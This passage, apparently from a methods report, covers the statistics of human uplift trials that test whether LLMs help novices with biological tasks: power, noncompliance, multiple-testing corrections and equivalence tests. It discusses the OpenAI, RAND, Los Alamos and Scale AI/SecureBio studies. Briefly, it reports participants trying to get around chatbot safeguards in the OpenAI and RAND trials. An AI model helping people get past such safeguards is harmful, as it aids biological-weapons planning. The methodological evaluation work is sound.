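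If that assumption fails, a progress score can show uplift even when LLM users are no more likely to finish the task. This matters because an attacker who completes four of five steps still has no weapon. In the 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found LLM users ahead on 21 of 22 steps, all but the final completion of a task.

Whether partial progress matters depends on why people stopped. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible if they stopped because they ran out of time, since an attacker has no eight-week deadline, but not if the last step needs something AI cannot supply.

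Help with earlier steps can raise overall success even when the last step is hard. Suppose 40% of controls reach the last step and 5% of those succeed at it, so 2% succeed overall. If AI raises the share who reach it to 80%, overall success doubles to 4%, provided that the additional people who get there are as good at the last step as the rest. They are probably worse, because they needed help to reach it, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

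In a *segmented* task, everyone attempts every segment, even after failing the one before, for instance by starting from a sample that staff supply. Suppose a task has three segments and 40.4% of controls pass each one, which multiplies to 6.6% for the whole chain. If AI raises each rate to 50.9%, the chain rises to 13.2%, a U of 2. Estimating the chain from the three separate rates takes about 200 people per arm instead of 526.

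That saving requires a person's results on different segments to be unrelated. If the same able people pass all three, the extra segments add little information, and multiplying the pass rates understates how many people could complete the chain.

Progress scores are most useful when they show no benefit from AI. If a large study finds that AI does not help people get further at any step, a big increase in final success is unlikely. If AI does help people get further, researchers still have to find out whether the extra progress leads to more final successes.

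Finer scores also need reliable grading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum agreement between graders of 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At 0.70, grading noise makes up 30% of the variation in scores, and the study needs 43% more people than it would with perfect grading. Averaging two graders' scores reduces that increase to about 21%.

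### More information from each participant

Much of the variation in scores in an uplift study comes from differences in participants' ability that are unrelated to AI. A *baseline covariate* is a measurement taken before randomization that predicts the outcome, such as a pre-test score. If its correlation with the final score is r, adjusting for it removes a fraction r² of the variance, so the required sample size falls to 1 − r² times what it would otherwise be.

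For a difference of half a standard deviation, the calculation runs:

1. without a pre-test: 104 people per arm
2. correlation between pre-test and final score: r = 0.5
3. variance that the pre-test explains: r² = 0.25
4. with the pre-test: 104 × 0.75 = 78 people per arm

The next table compares this with two other designs, assuming that any two scores from the same person correlate at 0.5.

| Design | Total participants | Main assumption |
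|---|---|---|
| One task each, no pre-test | 208 | Participants do not influence one another |
| One task each, with a pre-test | 156 | AI access cannot have affected the pre-test |
| Four tasks each, all in one arm | 130 | The average over the tasks is the quantity of interest |
| Two tasks each, one with AI and one without | 52 | Nothing carries over from the first task to the second |

Adjusting for covariates adds less power when success is rare. In the laboratory trial, nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the control arm, with an odds ratio of 1.95. If that ratio is per standard deviation of reasoning ability, adjusting for reasoning would reduce the required sample by about a tenth for cell culture, where about half of the controls succeeded, but by only 3% or 4% for an outcome with a 6.6% success rate.

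*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends measuring AI literacy and subject expertise beforehand and, in studies with fewer than 500 people, randomizing separately within levels of each. This keeps skilled AI users from landing mostly in one arm by chance. Hong and colleagues randomized separately within morning and afternoon sessions, but only to make sure there were enough workstations.

Giving each person more tasks has diminishing returns. With k tasks that correlate at ρ, the variance of a person's average score is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times the variance of a single score. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of tasks could only halve the required sample size, because the remaining variation is between people.

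A *crossover* design avoids that limit by having each person work both with and without AI, so that differences in ability cancel out. But people retain what an AI has taught them after they lose access. If half of its benefit persists, those who had AI first will show only half of the true difference. With equal numbers in each order, the study will measure three quarters of the effect and need about 1.8 times as many participants for the same power. This underestimate makes a safety study more likely to miss a real risk.

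Researchers can also *pool* results from several tasks into one estimate. Simple pooling assumes that AI helps equally on all of them, while partial pooling, which Hong and colleagues used in a later analysis, assumes only that the effects are similar. Either method can hide a danger confined to one task. If U is 5 on one step and 1 on each of four others, the typical uplift (the geometric mean) is only about 1.4, although U for the whole chain is 5.

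### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, used several of these methods at once. They recruited 57 biology novices in two groups:

- Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between LLM access and internet-only access from one task to the next.
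- Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience each worked in one condition, typically on a single long coding or design problem.

The 210 tasks came from eight sets of test problems, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. LLM users could consult several leading 2025 models and compare their answers. Participants submitted a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes.

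Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval as an odds ratio, and the accuracies they give fit that label. A rise from about 5% to just over 17% is an odds ratio of about 4 but a U of about 3.4. From a 5% base rate, the interval corresponds to a U of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The study therefore rules out both no uplift and a doubling, but does not settle whether uplift on these tasks reaches the example threshold of 5.

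The single figure also covers very different results:

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| "Fragment" coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| "Evasion" coding task | 0% | 0% | undefined |

LLM users did better than controls in seven of the eight sets. They also beat biology experts working without LLMs in three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

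The answer was clear partly because the study collected a lot of data from each person. It reports that participants made about 450 attempts at tasks, whereas the laboratory trial's main outcome was one pass-or-fail result per person. Most tasks were hard for controls but left AI users plenty of room to improve.

The effect was also large, because an LLM can answer a question on a screen by itself, but someone has to carry out its laboratory advice by hand. On a molecular biology test, the best LLM working alone scored 49% and novices with LLMs scored 25%. On another question set, LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%.

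The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this study with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the two odds ratios (4.16 and 0.78) differ by about 2.3 standard errors. But differences in participants, time limits and scoring may explain part of it.

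Although there were many attempts, the ten non-technical participants made nearly nine tenths of them, about 39 each. The results are therefore good evidence of what LLMs did for those ten people across many questions, but much weaker evidence of how novices in general would fare. The study also alternated conditions in a fixed pattern rather than at random, and some participants found questions from two of the sets online.

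### When participants do not follow their arm

*Contamination* occurs when control participants use AI anyway. *Non-use* occurs when people in the AI arm ignore it. Both make the arms more alike. If a share c of the controls gets the full benefit of AI and a share m of the AI arm gets none, and these people are otherwise typical, then

measured difference = (1 − c − m) × true difference

The required sample grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − c − m)². If the shares c and m add up to 20%, the study measures 80% of the true difference and needs 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56, times as many participants. That raises the sample from 526 people per arm to about 820. If the shares add up to 40%, the study needs almost 2.8 times the original sample.

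Noncompliance also shrinks the measured U. Suppose AI truly raises success from 6.6% to 33%, a U of 5, the example threshold. If 10% of each arm does not comply, the rates become 9.2% and 30.4%, and the measured U falls to 3.3, well below the threshold.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends two analyses. The main one, *intention to treat*, compares all participants according to the arm they were randomly assigned to. The second estimates the *complier average causal effect*, which is the effect on people who use AI if and only if the study assigns them to it. This estimate is the measured difference divided by 1 − c − m. In the example, dividing 21.1 points by 0.8 recovers the true effect of 26.4 points. The method assumes that assignment to the AI arm affects results only through AI use. Dividing corrects the estimate but does not restore the lost power, because it widens the confidence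 interval in the same proportion.

The second estimate is often more relevant to a safety decision, since an attacker who wants help from an AI will presumably use it. Dropping people who break the rules is less reliable because it undoes the randomization. In the laboratory trial, LLM users' advantage in cell culture was not significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who met the attendance requirement (80% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). The comparison among those 128 may be fair, but only if the people excluded from the two arms were alike.

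Contamination was probably minor in the laboratory trial, which blocked LLMs for controls. The four controls who admitted to using AI did so in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had received its full benefit, the required sample would have grown by only about 11%.

Paskov and colleagues collected other remedies from practitioners, such as scheduling the arms at different times and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. They also note that paying participants for success makes them try as hard as a real attacker might, but gives controls a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They logged use of their own platform but could not rule out that some controls used LLMs elsewhere.

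### Poor prompting and changing models

People who use an AI badly may gain no more than people who don't use it. If half of the AI arm cannot get useful answers, the measured effect halves and the required sample size quadruples. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone completely new to AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

The best LLMs often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that Zhang's participants left a good deal of help unused. In the laboratory trial, people who used LLMs more did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. The evidence is weak because the trial did not randomize the amount of use and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73.

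Practitioners suggest screening for AI skill, training participants, or accounting for skill in the analysis. Training can increase power, but the study then measures the effect on novices who are practised with AI instead of today's typical novices. The effect on practised novices usually matters more for safety decisions.

The models available to participants can also change during a study. GPT-5 became available in the laboratory trial with about a dozen of the 39 sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 came later. Suppose the older models gave no uplift, a new one would double the success rate, and people benefit in proportion to the time they have it. If they have the new model for only the last quarter of the study, the study will measure a quarter of the model's effect and need 16 times as many participants to detect that smaller effect.

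Silent updates are harder to handle. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a nominally unchanged model had begun refusing many more requests. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but it estimates the effect of a changing system. If the update reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same arm receive different treatments.

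Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of the study, but that version may be out of date by the time the results appear. Adding new models is more realistic, if researchers record which version each person used and when. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study and could then check that only 11% of participants had used it, with no significant effect on the results.

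### The Los Alamos pilot and the case against power

The Los Alamos researchers concluded from their pilot that uplift studies should not seek statistical power. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience in laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Participants had three days and two attempts to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

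| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row gives a U of 3, but the one-sided P value is 0.26 and the 95% interval is roughly 0.45 to 20. With one success among the controls, the result would have been significant only if all five ChatGPT users had succeeded. If the true rates were 20% and 60%, a study of this size would detect the difference about one time in seven. The later rows are harder to interpret because experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck.

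The researchers learned more from watching people than from counting successes. Volunteers who tried an earlier version with voice and video found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations suggest a possible safeguard in which AI systems refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

Their case for description over power is strong. People differ so much in aptitude and motivation, and success is so hard to define, that an average may describe nobody. Trials take weeks or months, and developers may replace the model before the results appear. Researchers can infer little about ChatGPT o1's successors from an estimate of its U, but if they know where novices get stuck and what kind of help gets them past those points, they can build tests to run on every new model without recruiting anyone.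 And if a study can include only ten people, a significance test will nearly always find no significant effect, which somebody may mistake for evidence of safety.

Differences between people add noise, which raises the number of participants needed, but randomization still makes the comparison fair, so this argument is partly wrong. Small samples also limit what researchers can describe. If AI gives one user in five a decisive breakthrough, researchers who watch five users have a 33% chance of seeing no breakthroughs.

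The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether to release the model. Anthropic had already used a trial in deciding on safeguards for Claude Opus 4, although the Los Alamos researchers write that uplift studies do not currently inform "go/no-go" decisions that need a single answer.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-release trial that compared novices planning with Beam to novices planning with an existing model, Kimi K3. The developer treated the trial as one input to its assessment of biological risk. The result was not statistically significant. The report acknowledges the small sample and an outlier but still concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices, a conclusion that a small comparison between two models cannot support.

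A release decision needs an upper limit on the risk, such as "U is below 2", with a stated level of confidence. Observation alone cannot supply that limit. Even if all five ChatGPT users had failed, the data would have been compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power and equivalence tests because they want evidence for any claim of safety. A team can combine observation with these tests, and *Principles and Guidelines* calls for researchers to collect chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the numbers.

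As a rule of thumb, the Los Alamos researchers suggest that the number of people in the AI group be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, this means at least 100 people. They reason that the study should be able to detect uplift that produces success about 1% of the time.

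With 100 people and a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 people. For any rare event, the number of people needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by the event's probability. If none of 299 people succeed, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

The rule also treats 100 people who each try once as equivalent to one person who tries 100 times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would eventually succeed about half the time, so such small rates matter. But some people may never succeed however often they try, while others may learn from each failure.

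One success among the AI users does not show that AI caused it. If no controls succeed, a one-sided exact test with equal arms needs at least five successes among the AI users to reach statistical significance. At a 1% success rate, a study would need about 915 people in each arm to have a 95% chance of seeing that many.

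## Testing many outcomes and looking more than once

Uplift studies take months, so researchers rarely measure only one outcome. They score several tasks in several ways, and each extra test makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. If AI makes no difference and a team runs five independent tests at an alpha of 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

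The Bonferroni correction brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5% by testing each outcome at 0.01, but it reduces power. With two-sided tests, 95% power for each outcome falls to about 85%, which triples the chance of missing a real effect, and 80% power falls to about 59%. (With one-sided tests, power falls to 83% and 56%.) Restoring 95% power takes 37% more participants, or 721 per arm instead of 526 to detect a doubling from the 6.6% base rate.

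The five tests are rarely independent, because the same people usually attempt every task. If the test results correlate at 0.5, five uncorrected one-sided tests produce at least one false positive about 17% of the time. An exact correction would set alpha at about 0.013 per test, only slightly looser than Bonferroni's 0.01.

### OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) prompted a public dispute over this trade-off early that year. At the time, OpenAI believed its trial was the largest human study of how AI affects access to dangerous biological information.

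OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students used the standard version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards.

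Each participant attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm it came from. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

| Outcome | Experts with GPT-4 | Students with GPT-4 |
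|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (points out of 10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (points out of 10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time taken | No reduction | No reduction |
| Self-rated difficulty | No significant change | No significant change |

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for every combination of metric, task and group. With five metrics, five tasks and two groups, that makes 50 comparisons, but OpenAI does not state in its description of the method how many it corrected for. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant. OpenAI also compared how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern, and again found no significant difference.

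OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. A footnote adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had assessed only that outcome and therefore had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

With 25 people per arm and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, a single test has 80% power only if the true difference is about 0.7 standard deviations. Dividing alpha by 50 raises the required difference to about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It had kept the trial small partly because each participant would learn more about creating biological threats.

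### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test and underreported a risk. In his view, the Bonferroni correction guards against fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no prior hypothesis and reports whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had one obvious prior question, whether access to an LLM makes people more accurate. A single test of total accuracy would have answered it, and according to OpenAI's own footnote, the answer was yes.

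Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. If GPT-4 made no difference, he reasoned, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, the same as getting five tails in five coin flips. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. He called for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test and no Bonferroni correction.

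These last two arguments are weaker than they look. The coin calculation assumes that the five tasks are independent, but the same 50 experts attempted them all. If chance put more skilled experts in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the chance of leading on all five rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 6. The comparison of four successes with one gives a U of 4, but the one-sided P value is 0.17. Marcus also picked that task after seeing the results.

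One argument for OpenAI's analysis is that, with 50 tests at 0.05, it should have expected two or three false positives even if GPT-4 were useless. Its report mentions no preregistered main outcome, and total accuracy was one of ten totals (five metrics in two groups) that it could have emphasized. Choosing that total because it was significant would have been what corrections are meant to prevent. OpenAI also disclosed the uncorrected result, released its raw data and said that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. It warned that false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives in this kind of study.

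Marcus is right that a Bonferroni correction across so many comparisons was a poor way to answer the study's central question. But a single uncorrected test is convincing only if researchers commit to it beforehand, and OpenAI's report mentions no such commitment. A reasonable compromise would have been to test total accuracy once in each group, at an alpha of 0.025. The footnote gives no P value, so readers would have to reanalyse the data to learn whether the result passes. Either way, a non-significant result cannot establish an upper limit, which is what "at most" claims.

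Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, judged the findings inconclusive and noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. He also criticized the scoring because participants who missed an early step received no credit for later steps they got right.

The statistical question is still open. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) supports part of Marcus's case by distinguishing joint claims from separate ones. A researcher who claims that AI helps with *at least one* of several tasks is making a joint claim and needs a correction, but one who makes a separate claim about each task does not, even if all the claims come from the same data.

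Hong and colleagues took the second approach in the 2025 laboratory trial, leaving their four secondary outcomes uncorrected because each reflected a distinct laboratory skill. This is consistent as long as readers also interpret each outcome separately. But someone who cites the cell culture result among regular attenders (P = 0.025) as evidence that LLMs help with *something* is making a claim about the outcomes jointly, and the result would not be significant after correction for even four tests.

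### Ways to handle several outcomes

The next table shows the chance that a study with five independent tasks raises an alarm under several approaches. It assumes one-sided tests and 80% power on each task before any correction.

| Approach | AI helps with no task | AI helps with all five | AI helps with one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests at 0.05 | 23% | over 99% | 84% |
| Five tests at 0.01 (Bonferroni) | 5% | 98% | 58% |
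| One primary task | 5% | 80% | 80% if researchers chose that task, 5% if not |
| Average of the five scores | 5% | over 99% | 30% |

A *single primary outcome* can be tested at the full alpha and is easy to interpret, but researchers have to guess where the danger lies. A *combined score* works well when AI helps a little with every task, which is how Marcus interpreted OpenAI's results. If AI helps with only one of the five tasks, averaging in the other four dilutes the effect.

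In *ordered testing*, researchers rank the outcomes in advance and test each at the full alpha, stopping at the first non-significant result. This limits the overall false-alarm rate to 5% but makes effects on later outcomes harder to detect. Even if AI helps with all five tasks, a study with 80% power on each has a 33% chance of reaching the last one and finding a significant effect. The most worrying outcome should therefore come first, provided the study has adequate power to test it.

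*False-discovery control* limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, ranks the P values from smallest to largest. With five results and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest with 0.01, the second with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05, then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the P values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, four are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Zhang and colleagues used this method across their sets of test problems when they compared how people with and without LLMs wrote their answers. The method suits a study that screens many tasks to decide which ones deserve a larger trial.

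*Hierarchical models* estimate all the effects together and pull extreme estimates towards the average. In the simplest version, if chance and real differences between tasks contribute equally to the spread of estimates, each estimate moves halfway to the average on a log scale. An observed U of 5 on one task, with a U of 1 on the other four, would shrink to about 2.6. This reduces false alarms without a stricter alpha, but it shrinks the estimate of a real danger confined to one task just as much as it shrinks a lucky result.

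Hong and colleagues fitted a model of this kind after seeing their results. For the core tasks, where the raw U was 0.79, the model estimated 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model) of 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The core estimate moved from below 1 to above 1 because the model also used data from tasks on which LLM users did better, so its reliability depends on the assumption that the effects are similar across tasks.

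Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting P values both with and without correction. If OpenAI had done this, the information in its footnote would have appeared in its main results, and readers could have applied their own standard. A developer still has to decide in advance which of the two P values it will use to trigger safeguards, because otherwise it can pick the more convenient one later.

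### How the decision rule changes the correction

Whether a study needs a correction for multiple testing depends on what the developer will do with the results. Under the rule "add safeguards if any outcome shows uplift", each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A correction limits false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss real uplift.

In the earlier illustration for setting alpha, we assumed a 30% chance that the system is dangerous and treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the danger affects only one of five tasks and each one-sided test has 95% power before correction. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, the expected loss is about 0.28 without a correction and 0.52 with Bonferroni. If the other assumptions stay the same, the correction lowers the expected loss only when a miss is less than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

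Suppose the rule is to declare the system safe only if every outcome is within its safety bound. The error to limit is then a false declaration of safety. If the true uplift on even one task is at or beyond its bound, the system can be declared safe only if it passes the test for that task, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing. Adding more tests cannot increase that chance, so no correction for multiple testing is necessary.

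However, a harmless system can easily fail at least one of the tests. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing all five is only 77%. If its chance on each is 80%, its chance of passing all five falls to 33%. To have a 95% chance of passing all five, it needs a 99% chance on each, which takes about 45% more participants than a 95% chance on each.

Both rules can apply to the same study. A system may trigger no alarm and still not meet the criteria for being declared safe, so the developer's plan has to specify what happens in that case.

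### Looking at the data early

Researchers who check results before a study ends are also running several tests. If they test at the two-sided 0.05 level halfway through and again at the end, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 8%. With five evenly spaced looks, it is about 14%. This is less than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes the data from the previous ones.

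*Alpha spending* divides the allowed false-alarm rate among the looks in advance. The table shows two common schemes for the earlier design of 526 people per arm, with one look added halfway through. Without that early look, the design has 95% power to detect U = 2.

| Scheme | P needed halfway | P needed at the end | Overall false-alarm rate | Chance of stopping halfway if U = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
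| No correction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8% | 72% |
| Pocock | 0.029 | 0.029 | 5% | 64% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.005 | 0.048 | 5% | 40% |

Medical researchers often prefer O'Brien–Fleming because it leaves the final test almost unchanged. The case for the Pocock scheme is stronger when the system is dangerous, because an early warning lets the developer add safeguards months sooner. Pocock needs roughly 10% more participants to keep the same final power. Under either scheme, a study that stops early will tend to exaggerate the uplift (the winner's curse).

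Stopping early to declare safety is much harder to justify. Halfway through this study, an ordinary test would miss a true U of 2 about 28% of the time. A developer who accepted a reassuring result at that point would release more than five times as many dangerous systems as one who waited until the study ended.

The meaning of an early look also depends on how the study collects data. Hong and colleagues started everyone together, so a halfway look would have compared progress after four weeks. In cell culture, LLM users succeeded about six days earlier on average, and a look then might have shown a gap that later narrowed as controls caught up. Faster success could matter for safety, but it is a different outcome from eventual success.

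Some newer methods remain valid no matter how often researchers check the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), about surveys that test many attributes at once, warns that continuous monitoring makes multiple testing worse, because researchers can notice a spurious pattern and let it influence when they stop. It recommends applying a Bonferroni correction to P values designed for continuous monitoring, or using *e-values*, a different measure of evidence. Unlike the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the version for e-values is guaranteed to control false discoveries no matter how the outcomes depend on one another.

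### Testing one model after another

Developers release new models every few months, and each may need its own uplift study. If a developer tests ten harmless models at an alpha of 0.05, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If it tests ten dangerous models, its chance of missing at least one is 40% at 95% power and 89% at 80% power.

Dividing alpha by ten would control false alarms but cause more misses. Each model involves a separate release decision, so having tested nine others is little reason to demand stronger evidence against the tenth. Misses are the bigger problem, since releasing even one dangerous model can be enough to cause serious harm. A 95% chance of catching all ten dangerous models requires 99.5% power in each study, which takes about 64% more participants than 95% power.

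A series of tests can also reveal a trend. *OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons*, a critique of OpenAI's later testing, reports that the company found o1-preview significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. OpenAI had not found this for GPT-4o or older models, and it raised its risk rating from low to medium. One positive result after several null results could be a false positive, but a steady increase in capability would produce the same pattern, so the result deserves more weight than an isolated one.

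Reusing a control arm saves money but can carry errors from one model's study to the next. If those controls happened to do unusually well, every later model would look safer than it is. Testing the same model repeatedly gives a developer more chances to get a null result and publish only that one. With three studies of a dangerous model, each with 80% power, the chance of at least one null result is 49%. Combining the data from all three would prevent this selective publication.

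Vaccaro and colleagues doubt that human trials can keep pace with releases. They propose a regression that predicts U from a model's scores on standard benchmarks, using data from past trials:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point. Developers would then run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift passes a set threshold. This would reduce the number of trials, but fitting the regression requires many past trials with comparable tasks, and few exist so far. Trials are also most needed for a model that scores far above all its predecessors, where the prediction is least reliable.

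### Preregistration and selective analysis

Researchers usually recommend preregistration to guard against false positives, but in safety work people may also have reasons to look for a null result.

If AI helps with none of five independent tasks, someone hoping to raise an alarm has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result to report. If AI helps with all five and each test has 80% power, someone hoping to reassure the public has a 67% chance of finding at least one non-significant result. A developer can also choose a stricter correction or a less sensitive outcome after seeing the data, and either choice will look cautious to readers who are used to worrying about false positives.

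In Hong and colleagues' trial, switching from a z-test to Fisher's exact test moved the one-sided P value for cell culture from below 0.05 to above it. A plain z-test on the counts gives about 0.04, while Fisher's test gave 0.059. They switched because successes were scarce on other tasks, although they were common in cell culture. They also lowered the success threshold for another task after the study ended, because the original one was unrealistic with the materials participants received. They disclosed both changes and finalized them before unblinding, so they could not have chosen either to favour an arm.

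*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to record such deviations as they happen and to separate confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. If a metric has to change during a study, researchers should report both the original and revised analyses. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. Whether a system passes a safety threshold depends on the numerical estimate, so the analyst's choices can change the result.

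The guidelines also discourage researchers from exploring new metrics after a null result. That is sensible if they would present their findings as confirmed, but in a safety study, exploration may uncover a risk that the main outcome missed. Walsh describes a study by the research organisation RAND in which teams of three planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. Partway through, the researchers saw that some teams were struggling to get around the chatbots' safeguards, so they added a team with extensive LLM experience. Its average score was nearly double that of the comparable teams. One extra team, whose members also had different skills, cannot show what the chatbot contributed, but its result is a good reason to plan a trial with experienced users. A preregistered plan can allow for this by stating that researchers will run a new study if an exploratory result is striking.

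## What a study that finds no effect can show

A non-significant result can come from a harmless system or from a study too small to detect a dangerous one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that interpreting such a result as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

Concluding that there is no effect because a result is not statistically significant can be a serious mistake. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a paper on significance thresholds, describes a trial of the painkiller Vioxx in which ten patients on the drug had blood-clot events such as heart attacks, compared with seven on an older painkiller. The P value was above 0.2, and the trial's researchers concluded that they had shown no difference. If the two groups were about the same size, these results are compatible with anything from about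 half to nearly four times the risk on the older drug. Merck, the manufacturer, later withdrew Vioxx and by August 2005 faced more than 4,200 lawsuits.

### Two studies with the same estimate

Both studies below are invented. They have the same success rates and the same U, but one has twenty times as many participants.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| People per arm | 75 | 1,500 |
| Successes without AI | 5 (6.7%) | 100 (6.7%) |
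| Successes with AI | 6 (8.0%) | 120 (8.0%) |
| U | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One-sided P value | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 90% confidence interval for U | 0.46 to 3.13 | 0.97 to 1.49 |

Either study could be reported as finding "no significant uplift". If the smallest uplift that matters for safety is U = 2, only Study B is reassuring, because Study A's data are compatible with a system that triples the success rate.

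The table uses 90% intervals because the upper end of each is a one-sided 95% limit. If the statistical model is right, that limit falls below the true U in 5% of studies.

### Two one-sided tests

No statistical procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, but researchers can reject effects large enough to matter. *Equivalence testing* does this by swapping the usual hypotheses, so the null hypothesis is that a meaningful difference exists and researchers need evidence to reject it.

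The most common method is the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure, which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) traces to work by Schuirmann in the 1980s. For a ratio such as U, the calculation uses natural logarithms, because they put halving and doubling at equal distances from no effect. With x₁ successes among n₁ controls and x₂ among n₂ AI users, the standard error of ln(U) is

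SE = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

Suppose the researchers decide in advance that any U between 0.5 and 2 is too close to 1 to matter. The procedure then runs:

1. Calculate ln(U) and its standard error. Both studies have ln(1.2) = 0.18, with a standard error of 0.58 in Study A and 0.13 in Study B.
2. Test the hypothesis that U is 2 or more. The estimate lies 0.51 below ln(2), which is 0.9 standard errors in Study A (P = 0.19) and 3.9 in Study B (P = 0.00004).
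3. Test the hypothesis that U is 0.5 or less. The estimate lies 0.88 above ln(0.5), which is 1.5 standard errors in Study A (P = 0.07) and 6.7 in Study B (P far below 0.00001).
4. Take the larger of the two P values as the result. Study B passes at 0.00004, and Study A fails at 0.19.

Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between the bounds gives the same answer as the two tests. The tests need no multiplicity correction. As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, U cannot be both above 2 and below 0.5, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the researchers can wrongly reject at most one.

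Failing an equivalence test does not show that an effect exists. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied equivalence tests to null results from a project that repeated cancer-biology experiments, and 11 studies gave no evidence for either an effect or its absence.

### The version that suits safety

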